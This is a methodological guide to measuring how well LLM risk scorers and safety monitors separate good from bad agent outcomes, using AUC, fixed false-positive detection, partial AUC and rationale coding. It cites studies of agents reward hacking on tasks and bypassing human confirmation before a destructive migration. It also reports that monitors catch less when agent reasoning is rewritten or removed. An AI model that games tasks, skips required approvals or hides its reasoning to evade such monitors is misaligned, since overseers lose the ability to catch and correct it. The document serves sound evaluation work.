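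Most of the experiments on crowded scores used models that grade the quality of answers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to risk scorers. But the mechanisms that crowd scores together don't depend on what the score measures.

**Printing only the likeliest score.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the score that appears on the screen is often just the likeliest one. Suppose a scorer reads two records and assigns these probabilities:

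| Record | Score 8 | Score 9 | Score 10 | Printed score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 9 | 8.75 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 9 | 9.40 |

The mean weights each score by its probability, so for the first record it is 8 × 0.40 + 9 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.15 = 8.75. Both records have a printed score of 9, but the second most likely score was 8 for the first record and 10 for the second. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that two different sets of probabilities can give the same printed score but different means.

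These ties are common. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLMs score pairs of responses from 1 to 9, where people had preferred one response in each pair. Taking the most likely score produced ties in 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the tied responses were compared by their mean scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each score, the response people preferred scored higher about 70% of the time, so taking only the most likely score had discarded real differences.

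The score probabilities contain less extra information when the model writes out its reasoning first, as most risk scorers do, because the reasoning largely determines the score. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score probabilities was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only one reasoning prompt per setting, and their models are now old, so developers should check how spread out their own scorer's probabilities are.

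Models tend to give certain scores more often than others, regardless of what they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five small open-weight models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus tended to produce the highest scores, Gemma scores at both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral a 1. A bias towards high scores could contribute to a ceiling effect.

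However, the preference for certain numbers depends on the task. It changed considerably when the researchers put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. Correcting for it usually improved the scores on three tasks but not on the fourth, which was to rate the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. On that task, every model except Prometheus gave most responses a 3, although 4 was the most common correct score. The random-number test had shown little preference for 3, so something else must have caused the excess of 3s, and the correction pushed even more scores towards 3.

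Kim and colleagues produced another unusual cluster of identical scores by changing the ends of the scale. When asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, GPT-5-mini returned 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have defaulted to a familiar round number near the top instead of the actual maximum. Looking only at the share of records at 7.2 would miss this, so it's worth checking the most common score as well as the highest.

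A short scale leaves more room for ties. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a yes-or-no verdict, the shortest possible scale, did worse than a 1-to-10 scale at low false positive rates. Lengthening a scale that already has several values reduces ties less reliably. When Wang, Zhang and Choi went from 9 points to 99 and still took the most likely score, ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

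A longer scale doesn't necessarily move scores away from the top, either. Kim and colleagues found that changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered GPT-5-mini's average grade from 97.4% to 93.3% of the maximum on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, but moved the average by less than 1.5 percentage points on the other five benchmarks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. Agreement with people isn't the same as separating good outcomes from bad, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a 0–10 scale is better than a 0–5 one.

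The description of the top score in a judge's prompt can raise or lower the share of cases that receive it. Kim and colleagues compared a prompt that listed the allowed scores with one that told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of programming problems, with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave the maximum to 11.4% of cases with the list and 65.7% with the instruction. On the Arena-Hard requests, with a different scale, the shares were 71.7% with the list and 63.3% with the instruction.

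### Causes that are still conjecture

Risk prompts often define a high score by what might happen. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, for example, reserves 0.6 to 0.85 for risky operations with "significant potential consequences". Almost any deletion in a live database has significant potential consequences, whether or not the user asked for it. A scorer that applies this wording literally, or does the same with a top score defined as an action that "could lead to" serious harm, would rate authorised and unauthorised deletions alike. Results from Kim and colleagues make this plausible, but their study tested descriptions of good answers, so the effect of "could lead to" on risk scores is a conjecture.

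A prompt that rewards caution might also fill the top of the scale. Suppose the prompt describes missing an attack as 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If p is the probability of an attack, flagging the record has the lower expected loss whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, which is true for any p above about 1%. This rule is sensible for setting a threshold, but if the scorer applies it to the score itself, records with a 2% and a 90% chance of being an attack both end up near 10. It is uncertain whether models do this. They might instead raise every score by a point or two, which would be an offset and much easier to deal with.

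Finally, the test cases may all be alarming. On a test set containing only deletions, the invented scorer from the previous section would look stuck at 9. Gautam and colleagues saw a related effect at the bottom of a scale when they used a stronger auditor.

A developer can easily check this explanation for a particular scorer by scoring a random sample of ordinary records and adding them to the plot. If the ordinary records get ones and twos, the scorer can use the rest of the scale but distinguishes poorly between alarming records. If they also get nines, the choice of test cases did not cause the ceiling.

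## Measuring separation and its uncertainty

We can calculate Scorer A's AUC by hand from its 10,000 pairs of one good and one bad outcome. For each score that bad outcomes received, we count the good outcomes that scored lower and those that tied.

| Score of the bad outcome | Bad outcomes | Good outcomes below it | Good outcomes tied with it | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
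| 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 875 | 1,225 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 100 | 150 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | | | 3,975 | 3,425 |

Ties count half, so

AUC = 0.3975 + ½ × 0.3425 ≈ 0.569.

Scorer B has 8,400 pairs in the right order and 1,325 ties, which gives 0.840 + ½ × 0.1325 ≈ 0.906.

With this many ties, mishandling them can change the result greatly. A program that counted ties as losses would give Scorer A an AUC of 0.40, apparently worse than guessing, and one that counted them as wins would give it 0.74. A quick check is to run the program on a made-up scorer that gives every case a 10, which should produce an AUC of 0.5.

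### The interval around an AUC

A different sample of 200 cases would have given Scorer A a slightly different AUC. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation, and DeLong and colleagues developed a common method for calculating it. The method first calculates the share of good outcomes that each bad outcome outscores, with ties again counting half. A bad outcome at 10 outscores 60 of the 100 good ones and ties with 40, so its share is 0.80. The method likewise calculates, for each good outcome, the share of bad outcomes that outscore it.

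| Score | Bad outcome: share of good ones it outscores | Good outcome: share of bad ones that outscore it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.425 | 0.675 |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.900 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.975 |

Averaged over the 100 cases in each group, both columns give the AUC of 0.569. The more the shares vary from case to case, the more the AUC depends on which cases happened to be in the test. Their variance is 0.0636 for the bad outcomes and 0.0783 for the good ones, so

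standard error = √(0.0636/100 + 0.0783/100) ≈ 0.038.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.495 to 0.643. It includes 0.5, so these 200 cases do not rule out that Scorer A performs at chance. Scorer B has a standard error of 0.020 and an interval from 0.866 to 0.946. DeLong's method ignores one small term in the variance, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains, but for Scorer A that term is about a hundredth of the total.

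The interval also doesn't rule out that Scorer A does better than chance. If its true AUC is 0.569, a test with about 240 good and 240 bad outcomes would have an 80% chance of excluding 0.5. But the extra labels would hardly affect the decision. Scorer A fails as a gate because it gives the top score to 40 of 100 good outcomes, and even the low end of the 95% interval for that share (31% to 50%) is far too high.

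### How many cases to collect

A developer planning a test needs a rough standard error before collecting any scores. *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning* approximates the variance of the AUC as 1/(6n), where n is the number of cases in each group. This is roughly the variance for a scorer that guesses at random and produces no ties. It gives a 95% interval of about ±0.16 with 25 cases in each group, ±0.08 with 100 and ±0.04 with 400, so halving the width takes four times as many cases.

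Good scorers need somewhat fewer cases for the same precision. Hanley's formula uses only the expected AUC and the number of cases. For Scorer B, it gives a standard error of 0.022, close to the 0.020 from DeLong's method. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found similarly close agreement across forty sets of real results, with the largest differences where one group had only 8 or 16 members.

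The smaller group limits the precision. With 20 bad outcomes and 20 good ones, the interval for a scorer that guesses at random is about ±0.18. Adding thousands more good outcomes narrows it only to about ±0.13, because the estimate still depends on the same 20 bad ones.

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If 100 bad records are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the scorer gives similar scores to all attempts at a task, the test has closer to 10 independent bad outcomes than 100. A bootstrap can account for this by recalculating the AUC on many new test sets, each drawn at random from the cases in the real one, with repeats allowed. For grouped records, it should draw whole tasks first and then attempts within them. A bootstrap that draws at more than one level is called hierarchical. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, uses one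 for its standard errors.

To compare two scorers, a developer should run both on the same cases and calculate an interval for the difference in AUC, because separate intervals for each scorer may overlap even when one is clearly better. Both scorers will tend to do poorly on the same cases, and DeLong's method can account for that.

Trained scorers need extra care when they are tested by cross-validation, in which a developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. The ten results aren't independent, because the training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between models that were equally good. A valid test should find a difference about 5% of the time, but DeLong's test found one 21% of the time after one round of tenfold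 cross-validation and 77% after thirty rounds. A separate test set never used in training avoids this problem. Scorers that are only prompted avoid it too, unless the developer revised the prompt after seeing results on the same cases.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

If reviewers can tolerate a false positive rate of up to 5%, Scorer B detects 70% of bad outcomes with a threshold of 10. Scorer A detects none within that limit, because even with a threshold of 10 it flags 40% of good outcomes.

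Some software will report a higher detection rate at 5% false positives because it interpolates between thresholds. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold and joins the points with straight lines. This plot is called the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives this area and the pair count with ties at one half as the same quantity. For Scorer A, the first line runs from the origin, where nothing is flagged, to the point at 40% false positives and 50% detection, so the interpolated detection rate at 5% false positives is 6.25%.

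A gate could catch 6.25% of bad outcomes by flagging only a random one in eight of the records scored ten. It would also flag 5% of good outcomes, so it would do little better than flagging records at random. Anyone who reports detection at a fixed false-positive rate should therefore say whether a real threshold produces it.

The measured rates are also uncertain. Scorer B's 5% false positive rate comes from 5 false alarms among 100 good outcomes, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Its 70% detection rate has a 95% interval from 60% to 78%. With only 100 good outcomes, the test can't measure a false positive rate between zero and 1%.

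### Equal AUCs, unequal detection

AUC is also the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 0% to 5% therefore contributes only a twentieth of the average, although it may be the only part an operator can use. Two more invented scorers show how much this can hide:

- The first gives 5% of good outcomes higher scores than any bad outcome, and the other 95% lower scores than any bad outcome.
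- The second gives 90% of bad outcomes higher scores than any good outcome, and ranks the remaining 10% no better than guessing.

Both scorers have an AUC of 0.95, but which one is better depends on the false positive rate reviewers can tolerate. At 1%, the first catches nothing and the second catches about 90%. At 5%, the first catches everything and the second catches about 90.5%.

Real monitors show a milder version of this. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 records of agents cheating on command-line tasks and 2,352 records of legitimate solutions. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each record was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated the test with two altered versions of the cheating records.

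| Version of the hacks | AUC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | Mean score, hacks | Mean score, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.968 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.947 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Commands and results only | 0.917 | 44% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

From the first row to the last, AUC falls by only 0.05, while the detection rate falls by almost half. A developer who saw only the AUCs might conclude that the monitor works well enough without the agent's reasoning.

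The first and last rows need some caution. The average for the legitimate records is the same to four decimal places in every row, which suggests that those records kept their reasoning throughout. If so, the last row compares stripped hacks with unstripped legitimate records, and the result might change if both groups were stripped. The first row probably overstates the separation, because the full records of the hacks still contained the instruction to cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of about 0.97 from the first two actions of such records.

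Belenky and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with their own detector on the hacks with rewritten reasoning, after removing records that still referred to the instruction. The detector is a small neural network with 14 million parameters, followed by a logistic regression that turns its output into a probability of hacking. They estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record as GPT-5.4.

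| Detector | Test records | AUC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 442 | 0.951 | 71% |
| Small network | 690 | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small network | 442 | 0.965 | 91% |

The first two rows are the paper's main comparison. Both AUCs are about 0.95, but the small network catches 83% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 catches 71%. The two rows use different test sets, though. The small network's set is larger and includes 248 records of agents that were told to cheat but failed, which are harder to tell from hacks. On the same 442 records, the small network's AUC is only 0.014 higher, but it catches 202 of the 223 hacks, while GPT-5.4 catches 159.

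GPT-5.4 gave those 248 records a median suspicion of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary legitimate work. Belenky and colleagues left them out of GPT-5.4's test because the agents' reasoning openly discusses the instruction to cheat, and they consider the high scores correct. Some of the agents may also have tried to cheat and failed. But if the label is a successful hack, as it is for the small network, these records are good outcomes with very high scores, and including them would have made GPT-5.4's false positive rate much higher.

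The small network has weaknesses that neither measure shows. It learned from other records in the same dataset, while GPT-5.4 only received a prompt. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the test records, the network's AUC fell to 0.62 and its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell to 9%. In a constructed text sequence, replacing one token raised the network's estimated probability of hacking from 0.003 to 0.877.

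Detection at a fixed false positive rate also varies more than AUC, because it depends on a single threshold. The smaller test set has 219 good outcomes, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to about 11 records, and the scores of those few records determine the threshold. Belenky and colleagues removed the most telling actions from each record and scored it again with GPT-5.4. The detection rate was 60% with one action removed, 58% with two, 62% with three and 61% with five. They attribute the uneven results to small shifts near the threshold, not to any real improvement from removing a third action.

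### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is a compromise between the two measures. It takes only the area under the ROC curve up to the highest false positive rate that an operator would accept. The raw area is hard to interpret, so researchers usually rescale it with a formula by McClish. If β is the highest acceptable rate, a guessing scorer has a partial area of β²/2 and a perfect one has β, and

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)).

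A scorer that guesses at random then gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, as with ordinary AUC. With a limit of 5%, Scorer A's area of 0.00156 becomes 0.503, and Scorer B's area of 0.0175 becomes 0.667.

Partial AUC uses more of the scores than detection at a single threshold does, but it depends on the chosen limit on the false positive rate. Raising that limit from 5% to 10% increases Scorer B's partial AUC from 0.667 to 0.757. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns about this dependence and adds that comparisons of partial AUCs may lack the statistical power to detect a real difference. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example from McClish's work on reading CT scans, in which two ROC curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0% to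 10%.

Partial area is also a problem for scorers that use few values. *pROC*, the paper on a widely used software package of that name, describes how the package fills in missing parts of the curve with straight lines. Scorer B has no threshold with a false positive rate between 0% and 5%, so its whole partial area in that range comes from a line between two points. For a scorer with ten or fewer possible scores, the detection rates at its actual thresholds are more informative than the partial area.

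### Multiplying two rates

To compare many models and monitors with a single number, Guan and colleagues multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate, which is the share of good outcomes that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of 0, so its product is 0. One that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Lowest score flagged | Scorer A | Scorer B |
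|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| 9 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.21 | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 |
| 8 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0 |

Scorer A's best result is barely above random flagging. For Scorer B, the product is the same at thresholds 10 and 9, although the false positive rate is 5% at one and 30% at the other. The measure treats missed bad outcomes and false alarms alike, but an operator with limited reviewers can't treat them alike. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post that defends this kind of measure, acknowledges the problem. A monitor that catches 64% of bad outcomes with no false alarms has the same product as one that catches 80% of them but falsely flags 20% of good outcomes.

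Its advantage over the older alternatives is that it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad outcomes in the test. Accuracy, the share of cases judged correctly, can be high just because bad outcomes are rare. If 0.1% of outcomes are bad, a scorer that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. *PSA*, a post on reporting classifier results in alignment research, points out that a better classifier can look worse because someone set its threshold badly. Scorer B is 50% accurate with a threshold of 7 and 82.5% with a threshold of 10.

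F1 also depends on the mix of good and bad outcomes, because it includes precision. *CoT monitorability* describes a hypothetical monitor, applied to several models, with true positive and true negative rates of 99%. Its F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time. For one that misbehaves 1% of the time, the post gives 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66. F1 still falls with the corrected figure, even though the monitor separates good outcomes from bad equally well for both models. The product of its true positive and true negative rates is 0.98 in both cases.

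The product can also fail to penalize a monitor that flags everything. One group of tests by Guan and colleagues uses mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. The monitor has to find one of those routes in the reasoning behind a correct answer. The researchers could not define a sound set of negatives for these tests, so they set the true negative rate to 1, which means a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect result. They wrote a separate set of negative cases by hand to check for monitors that do this.

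On most of Guan and colleagues' misbehaviour tests, a low product came mainly from false alarms. They had not set the monitors' thresholds to a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, where they expect the rate to be lower. A different threshold might therefore improve some of the low products. Anyone who reports the product should give both rates next to it.

### The score gap

*Paranoid Monitors*, a study of monitors reading long agent records, measures separation by the score gap, which is the mean score of bad outcomes minus the mean score of good ones. The study calls this the suspicion gap. The score gap is 9.30 − 9.05 = 0.25 for Scorer A and 9.65 − 8.35 = 1.30 for Scorer B. In the study, standard monitors scored benign records higher than malicious ones once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens.

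Adding the same amount of excess suspicion to every score doesn't change AUC. It doesn't change the gap between the mean scores of good and bad outcomes either, because both means rise equally, so the gap is no better than AUC at detecting this kind of offset. To detect it, a developer has to check the mean score of good outcomes or the false positive rate at the threshold in use.

Nor does AUC miss the failure in *Paranoid Monitors*. If good outcomes usually score above bad ones, AUC falls below 0.5.

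The gap has a fault that AUC doesn't share, which is that it ignores how widely the scores spread. Suppose one scorer gives every good outcome a 4 and every bad outcome a 5. Its gap is 1 and its AUC is 1. Another gives every good outcome a 3, a quarter of bad outcomes a 10 and the rest a 2. Its gap is also 1, but its AUC is 0.25, because three quarters of the bad outcomes score below all the good ones. (Even this scorer has a use. A gate at 10 would catch a quarter of the bad outcomes without any false alarms, which neither the gap nor the AUC reveals.)

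The gap is easier to interpret when divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which gives about 0.3 for Scorer A and 2.3 for Scorer B. This measure still describes averages, while a gate depends on the highest-scoring good outcomes. In the *Terminal Wrench* experiment, the gap was 17% smaller for the bare commands than for the full records (0.65 versus 0.78), but detection at a 5% false positive rate was 47% lower.

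| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.569 | 0.906 | Includes thresholds that nobody would use |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 0% | 70% | Hangs on a few high-scoring good outcomes |
| Standardised partial AUC up to 5% | 0.503 | 0.667 | Depends on the limit and on straight lines between thresholds |
| Product of the two rates at a threshold of 10 | 0.30 | 0.665 | Treats misses and false alarms alike |
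| Score gap | 0.25 | 1.30 | Ignores spread |

If a scorer will act as a gate, the most important measure should be its detection rate at a false positive rate reviewers can handle, reported with the number of cases behind each rate. AUC with its interval is also useful because it is steadier. The gap and the product are better suited to tracking one scorer over time than to deciding whether to rely on it.

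### When there are no false alarms

A gate that handles a lot of traffic needs a false positive rate far below 5%. If 0.1% of cases are bad, even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false alarms as correct ones. At rates this low, a test may produce no false alarms, and the developer has to work out how low a false positive rate that result supports.

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n good outcomes is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one false alarm. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

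| Good outcomes, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 550 | 0.55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row is the size of a real test set. *releasing benign trajectories for monitoringbench* announces 550 benign agent records, matched by model and task to an existing set of attacks. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 0.55%, or 55 false alarms in every 10,000 benign records.

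These limits have 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 3,000 good outcomes would support a limit of about 0.15%. A single false alarm among the 3,000 would raise the 95% limit to about 0.16%. The rule also applies to misses, so a scorer that catches all 60 bad outcomes in a test may still miss up to 5% of bad outcomes in use.

The good outcomes have to be independent and resemble the traffic the scorer will be used to score. Three thousand records from one project support a low false-alarm rate only for that project, and three thousand spelling corrections support one only for spelling corrections. The rule also fails if the developer tried twenty prompts and kept the one that happened to raise no false alarms on these records. The chosen prompt then needs to be tested on a fresh set.

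Label errors matter more at such low rates, because three mislabelled records in 3,000 can produce an apparent rate of 0.1%. With so few flags, a person can check every one.

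## Reading the scorer's reasoning to find what it flags

Scorer A barely separates good outcomes from bad (AUC 0.569), and the easiest way to look for what it responds to instead is to read its rationales. But a handful of plausible warnings proves little, and a reader who already knows which outcomes were bad tends to find the warnings about them convincing. A developer can address both problems by sampling rationales from the whole range of scores, labeling the reasons in each with the outcomes hidden, and then counting how often each reason appears among good and bad outcomes.

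### Sampling the rationales and hiding the labels

The sample needs both good and bad outcomes, with high and low scores for each. A reason that appears in most false alarms may be just as common in correct alarms, or in records with low scores, and someone who reads only the false alarms can't tell. For a scorer like A, which never goes below 7, the low scores are the 7s and 8s.

Forty rationales in each group are enough to find large differences, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups' shares extends at most about 22 percentage points either way. The developer should pick the rationales at random within each group, because the most striking ones are unlikely to be typical.

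Someone who won't be coding the rationales then removes the outcome labels and scores and shuffles the rationales. Many rationales mention the score in their text ("this warrants a 9"), so this person removes those phrases too. Two people independently code each rationale using a fixed list of codes. They can draft the list from about twenty other rationales, which they leave out of the count.

Each coder should read the rationale and list the claims in it before opening the record to check them. A coder who starts with the record will already have an opinion about the outcome, and may read that opinion into a vague rationale.

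### What to code

| Question | A sound reason for a high score | A reason that suggests a fault |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence does the rationale cite? | A particular command in the record | Only the topic, or a command that isn't in the record |
| Whose act was it? | The agent's | The user's, or that of whoever wrote a web page the agent read |
| Did anyone do harm or attempt it? | The agent uploaded a password file | Somebody "could" misuse the file later |
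| Which rule did the scorer apply? | The definition in its prompt | Whether the agent finished its task |

Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains a planted instruction to send out passwords, and the agent ignores the instruction. A scorer gives the record a risk score of 9 and quotes the instruction. The quotation is accurate, but the page's author committed the hostile act, and the agent behaved well. A coder who recorded only the evidence the scorer quoted would miss this mistake.

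The question about harm has three possible answers: harm done, harm attempted and harm imagined. For a gate, even a failed attempt is a good reason for a high score. Harm is imagined if it depends on steps that nobody in the record took, as when a scorer describes what a thief might do with a file that never left the company's machine.

The question a scorer is asked can matter more than its ability. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models judge explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, a ceiling effect. Those ratings barely distinguished explanations whose advice would get the request approved from those whose advice would not (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). One of the same models had an AUC of 0.96 when asked whether changing exactly the facts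 in the explanation would get the request approved. The first question partly tested something else, since a correct explanation can still give incomplete advice, but its ratings didn't track the study's separate measure of fidelity either (0.54 to 0.56).

Once the coders have finished, the developer can restore the scores and check whether each one follows from its rationale. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied this check in *ConsisGuard* to safety classifiers that write out their reasoning. They found that some rationales identified a harm but ended in a verdict of "safe", while others gave no grounds for blocking but ended in "unsafe". They also checked whether each rationale applied the written safety policy correctly, because a verdict can follow from its rationale even when the rationale misreads the policy.

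A rationale that fits its verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right. In one comparison in *ConsisGuard*, a model trained with a standard preference method had a higher consistency score than the researchers' own model (9.65 versus 9.36) but was slightly worse at detecting harmful prompts (an F1 of 80.7 versus 81.6). In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, human annotators flagged only 1.8% of rationales for contradicting their conclusion. They found that the reasoning matched the verdict as well when the verdict was wrong as when it was right.

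A language model can code thousands of rationales, but people need to check a sample of its work. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the seven judges under test, to decide whether each judge's rationale named the relevant error. They compared its decisions with human ones on 120 rationales. Comparing two model coders with each other can't replace this human check. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but the pattern they shared differed from the humans' judgment.

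### Counting the reasons behind Scorer A's tens

Suppose Scorer A rates a chatbot's answers, and the coders have read the rationales for all 90 answers that scored 10. Two reasons for the score are common. One is that the answer deals with a dangerous topic, such as poisons, and the other is that it supplies a working step, meaning one a reader could carry out. A rationale can give both.

| Reason in the rationale | 40 good outcomes | 50 bad outcomes | Difference (95% interval) |
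|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topic | 34 (85%) | 41 (82%) | −3 points (−18 to +12) |
| The output supplies a working step | 4 (10%) | 30 (60%) | +50 points (+34 to +66) |

The topic appears in more than four fifths of the rationales in both groups. Suppose it appears in only 10 of the 40 rationales for answers that scored 7 or 8. The topic is then associated with top scores but not with bad outcomes, which is the pattern we would expect if it were causing the ceiling effect. If it appeared in 34 of the 40 instead, it would more likely be a stock phrase that Scorer A uses for every answer.

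Whether the rationale mentions a working step separates the two groups far better than the score does. A gate that blocked only answers that scored 10 and whose rationale mentioned a working step would catch 30 of the 100 bad outcomes and block 4 of the 100 good ones, whereas Scorer A alone catches nothing within a 5% limit on false positives. Using the working step to break ties at 10 would improve the AUC much less, from 0.569 to 0.619. Of the 2,000 tied pairs, 1,080 would be in the right order, 80 would be in the wrong order, and 840 would still be tied.

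These figures are optimistic because they come from the same answers that suggested the reason. If the coders count twenty reasons unrelated to the outcome, about one of them will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. The developer should therefore count the promising reasons again on new cases.

The coders also have to agree on what each code means, and raw agreement can be misleading when a code is very common. Suppose they give the same answer about "dangerous topic" for 80 of the 90 rationales, or 89%. If each of them applies the code to 83% of the rationales, they would agree on 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

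kappa = (0.89 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.6.

A low kappa usually means that the code needs a clearer definition.

Finally, the coders should check the answers themselves for a working step. The rationales for 20 of the 50 bad answers don't mention one. If one of these answers contains a working step, Scorer A either missed it or left it out of the rationale. If it doesn't, something else must have made the answer bad, and the list of codes is incomplete. The four good answers whose rationales mention a working step may be mislabeled, or the rationales may describe a step that isn't there.

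### Apollo Research's study of 16 judges

Apollo Research's July 2026 study of coding agents contains examples of these faults. The researchers took AI coding sessions, some collected internally and some from the public SWE-chat dataset, and used a language model to insert failures into them. A filter then removed implausible results. The failures were of five kinds: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and wider safety and security problems such as weak authentication.

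Each of the 16 judges read a whole record and a written guide to scoring one kind of failure, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to the organisation). The prompt named the kind of failure but left out what the researchers had inserted, where it was and how severe they meant it to be.

The two cases described earlier, the unrequested production run and the public website token, show how differently judges can weigh the same facts.

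| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) | What the rationales made of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | The run was "minor excessive agency", since the fix was correct, the pipeline finished without errors and the system was internal |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | The run was a material failure but recoverable; the token was public by design |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | As for Opus 4.8 |
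| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | The agent's reasoning about public and secret tokens amounted to fully secure handling |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | As for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | The lack of permission for the run mattered most; the token had few privileges, but committing it still counted heavily |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | As for GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Not reported | 8 | The token could lead to the widest possible public exposure |

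Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation in the production run and still gave it a 2. It based its score on how the run turned out, while GPT-5.5 based its score on what the agent had permission to do. In the token case, GPT-5.5 mentioned the fact that made the token harmless and still gave a 7. A coder who checked only whether each rationale mentioned the important facts would have found nothing wrong with either judge, because the difference appears only in the rule they applied.

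Apollo Research found similar patterns across the full set. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often scored how well the agent had completed its task instead of how severe the violation was. A scorer that does this can give a bad outcome a low score because the agent completed its task.

Other judges exaggerated harm. GPT-5.4 Nano constructed worst-case scenarios from routine actions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated violations as production incidents regardless of context. This can push the scores of good outcomes to the top of the scale.

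Several judges identified a violation and then discounted it. The Claude models often did this when the work looked local or internal, or when the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 Mini also discounted violations heavily because of the session's context. Discounting violations because the work looks internal can place a grave violation on an internal system below a trivial one elsewhere. This is more serious than discounting every violation equally, which would lower the scores without changing their order.

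Gemini 3.1 Pro tended not to flag behaviour that nobody had explicitly forbidden, or anything in sessions that looked like authorised work. In one example, an agent bypassed requests for human confirmation before a destructive database migration. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations.

Apollo Research describes these habits without counting them, so they are best treated as candidates for a developer's own list of codes. Each kind of failure is also worth coding separately, because a single judge's Spearman correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between kinds. Unauthorised deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

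### Labels made by other models

Language models produced the study's reference scores in stages of scoring, review and correction, with access to the details of the inserted failure. Apollo Research revised this pipeline until it matched the researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 cases that they reviewed by hand. That agreement is reassuring, but it is probably somewhat inflated because the pipeline was revised to achieve it. The researchers think it plausible that the pipeline has systematic biases.

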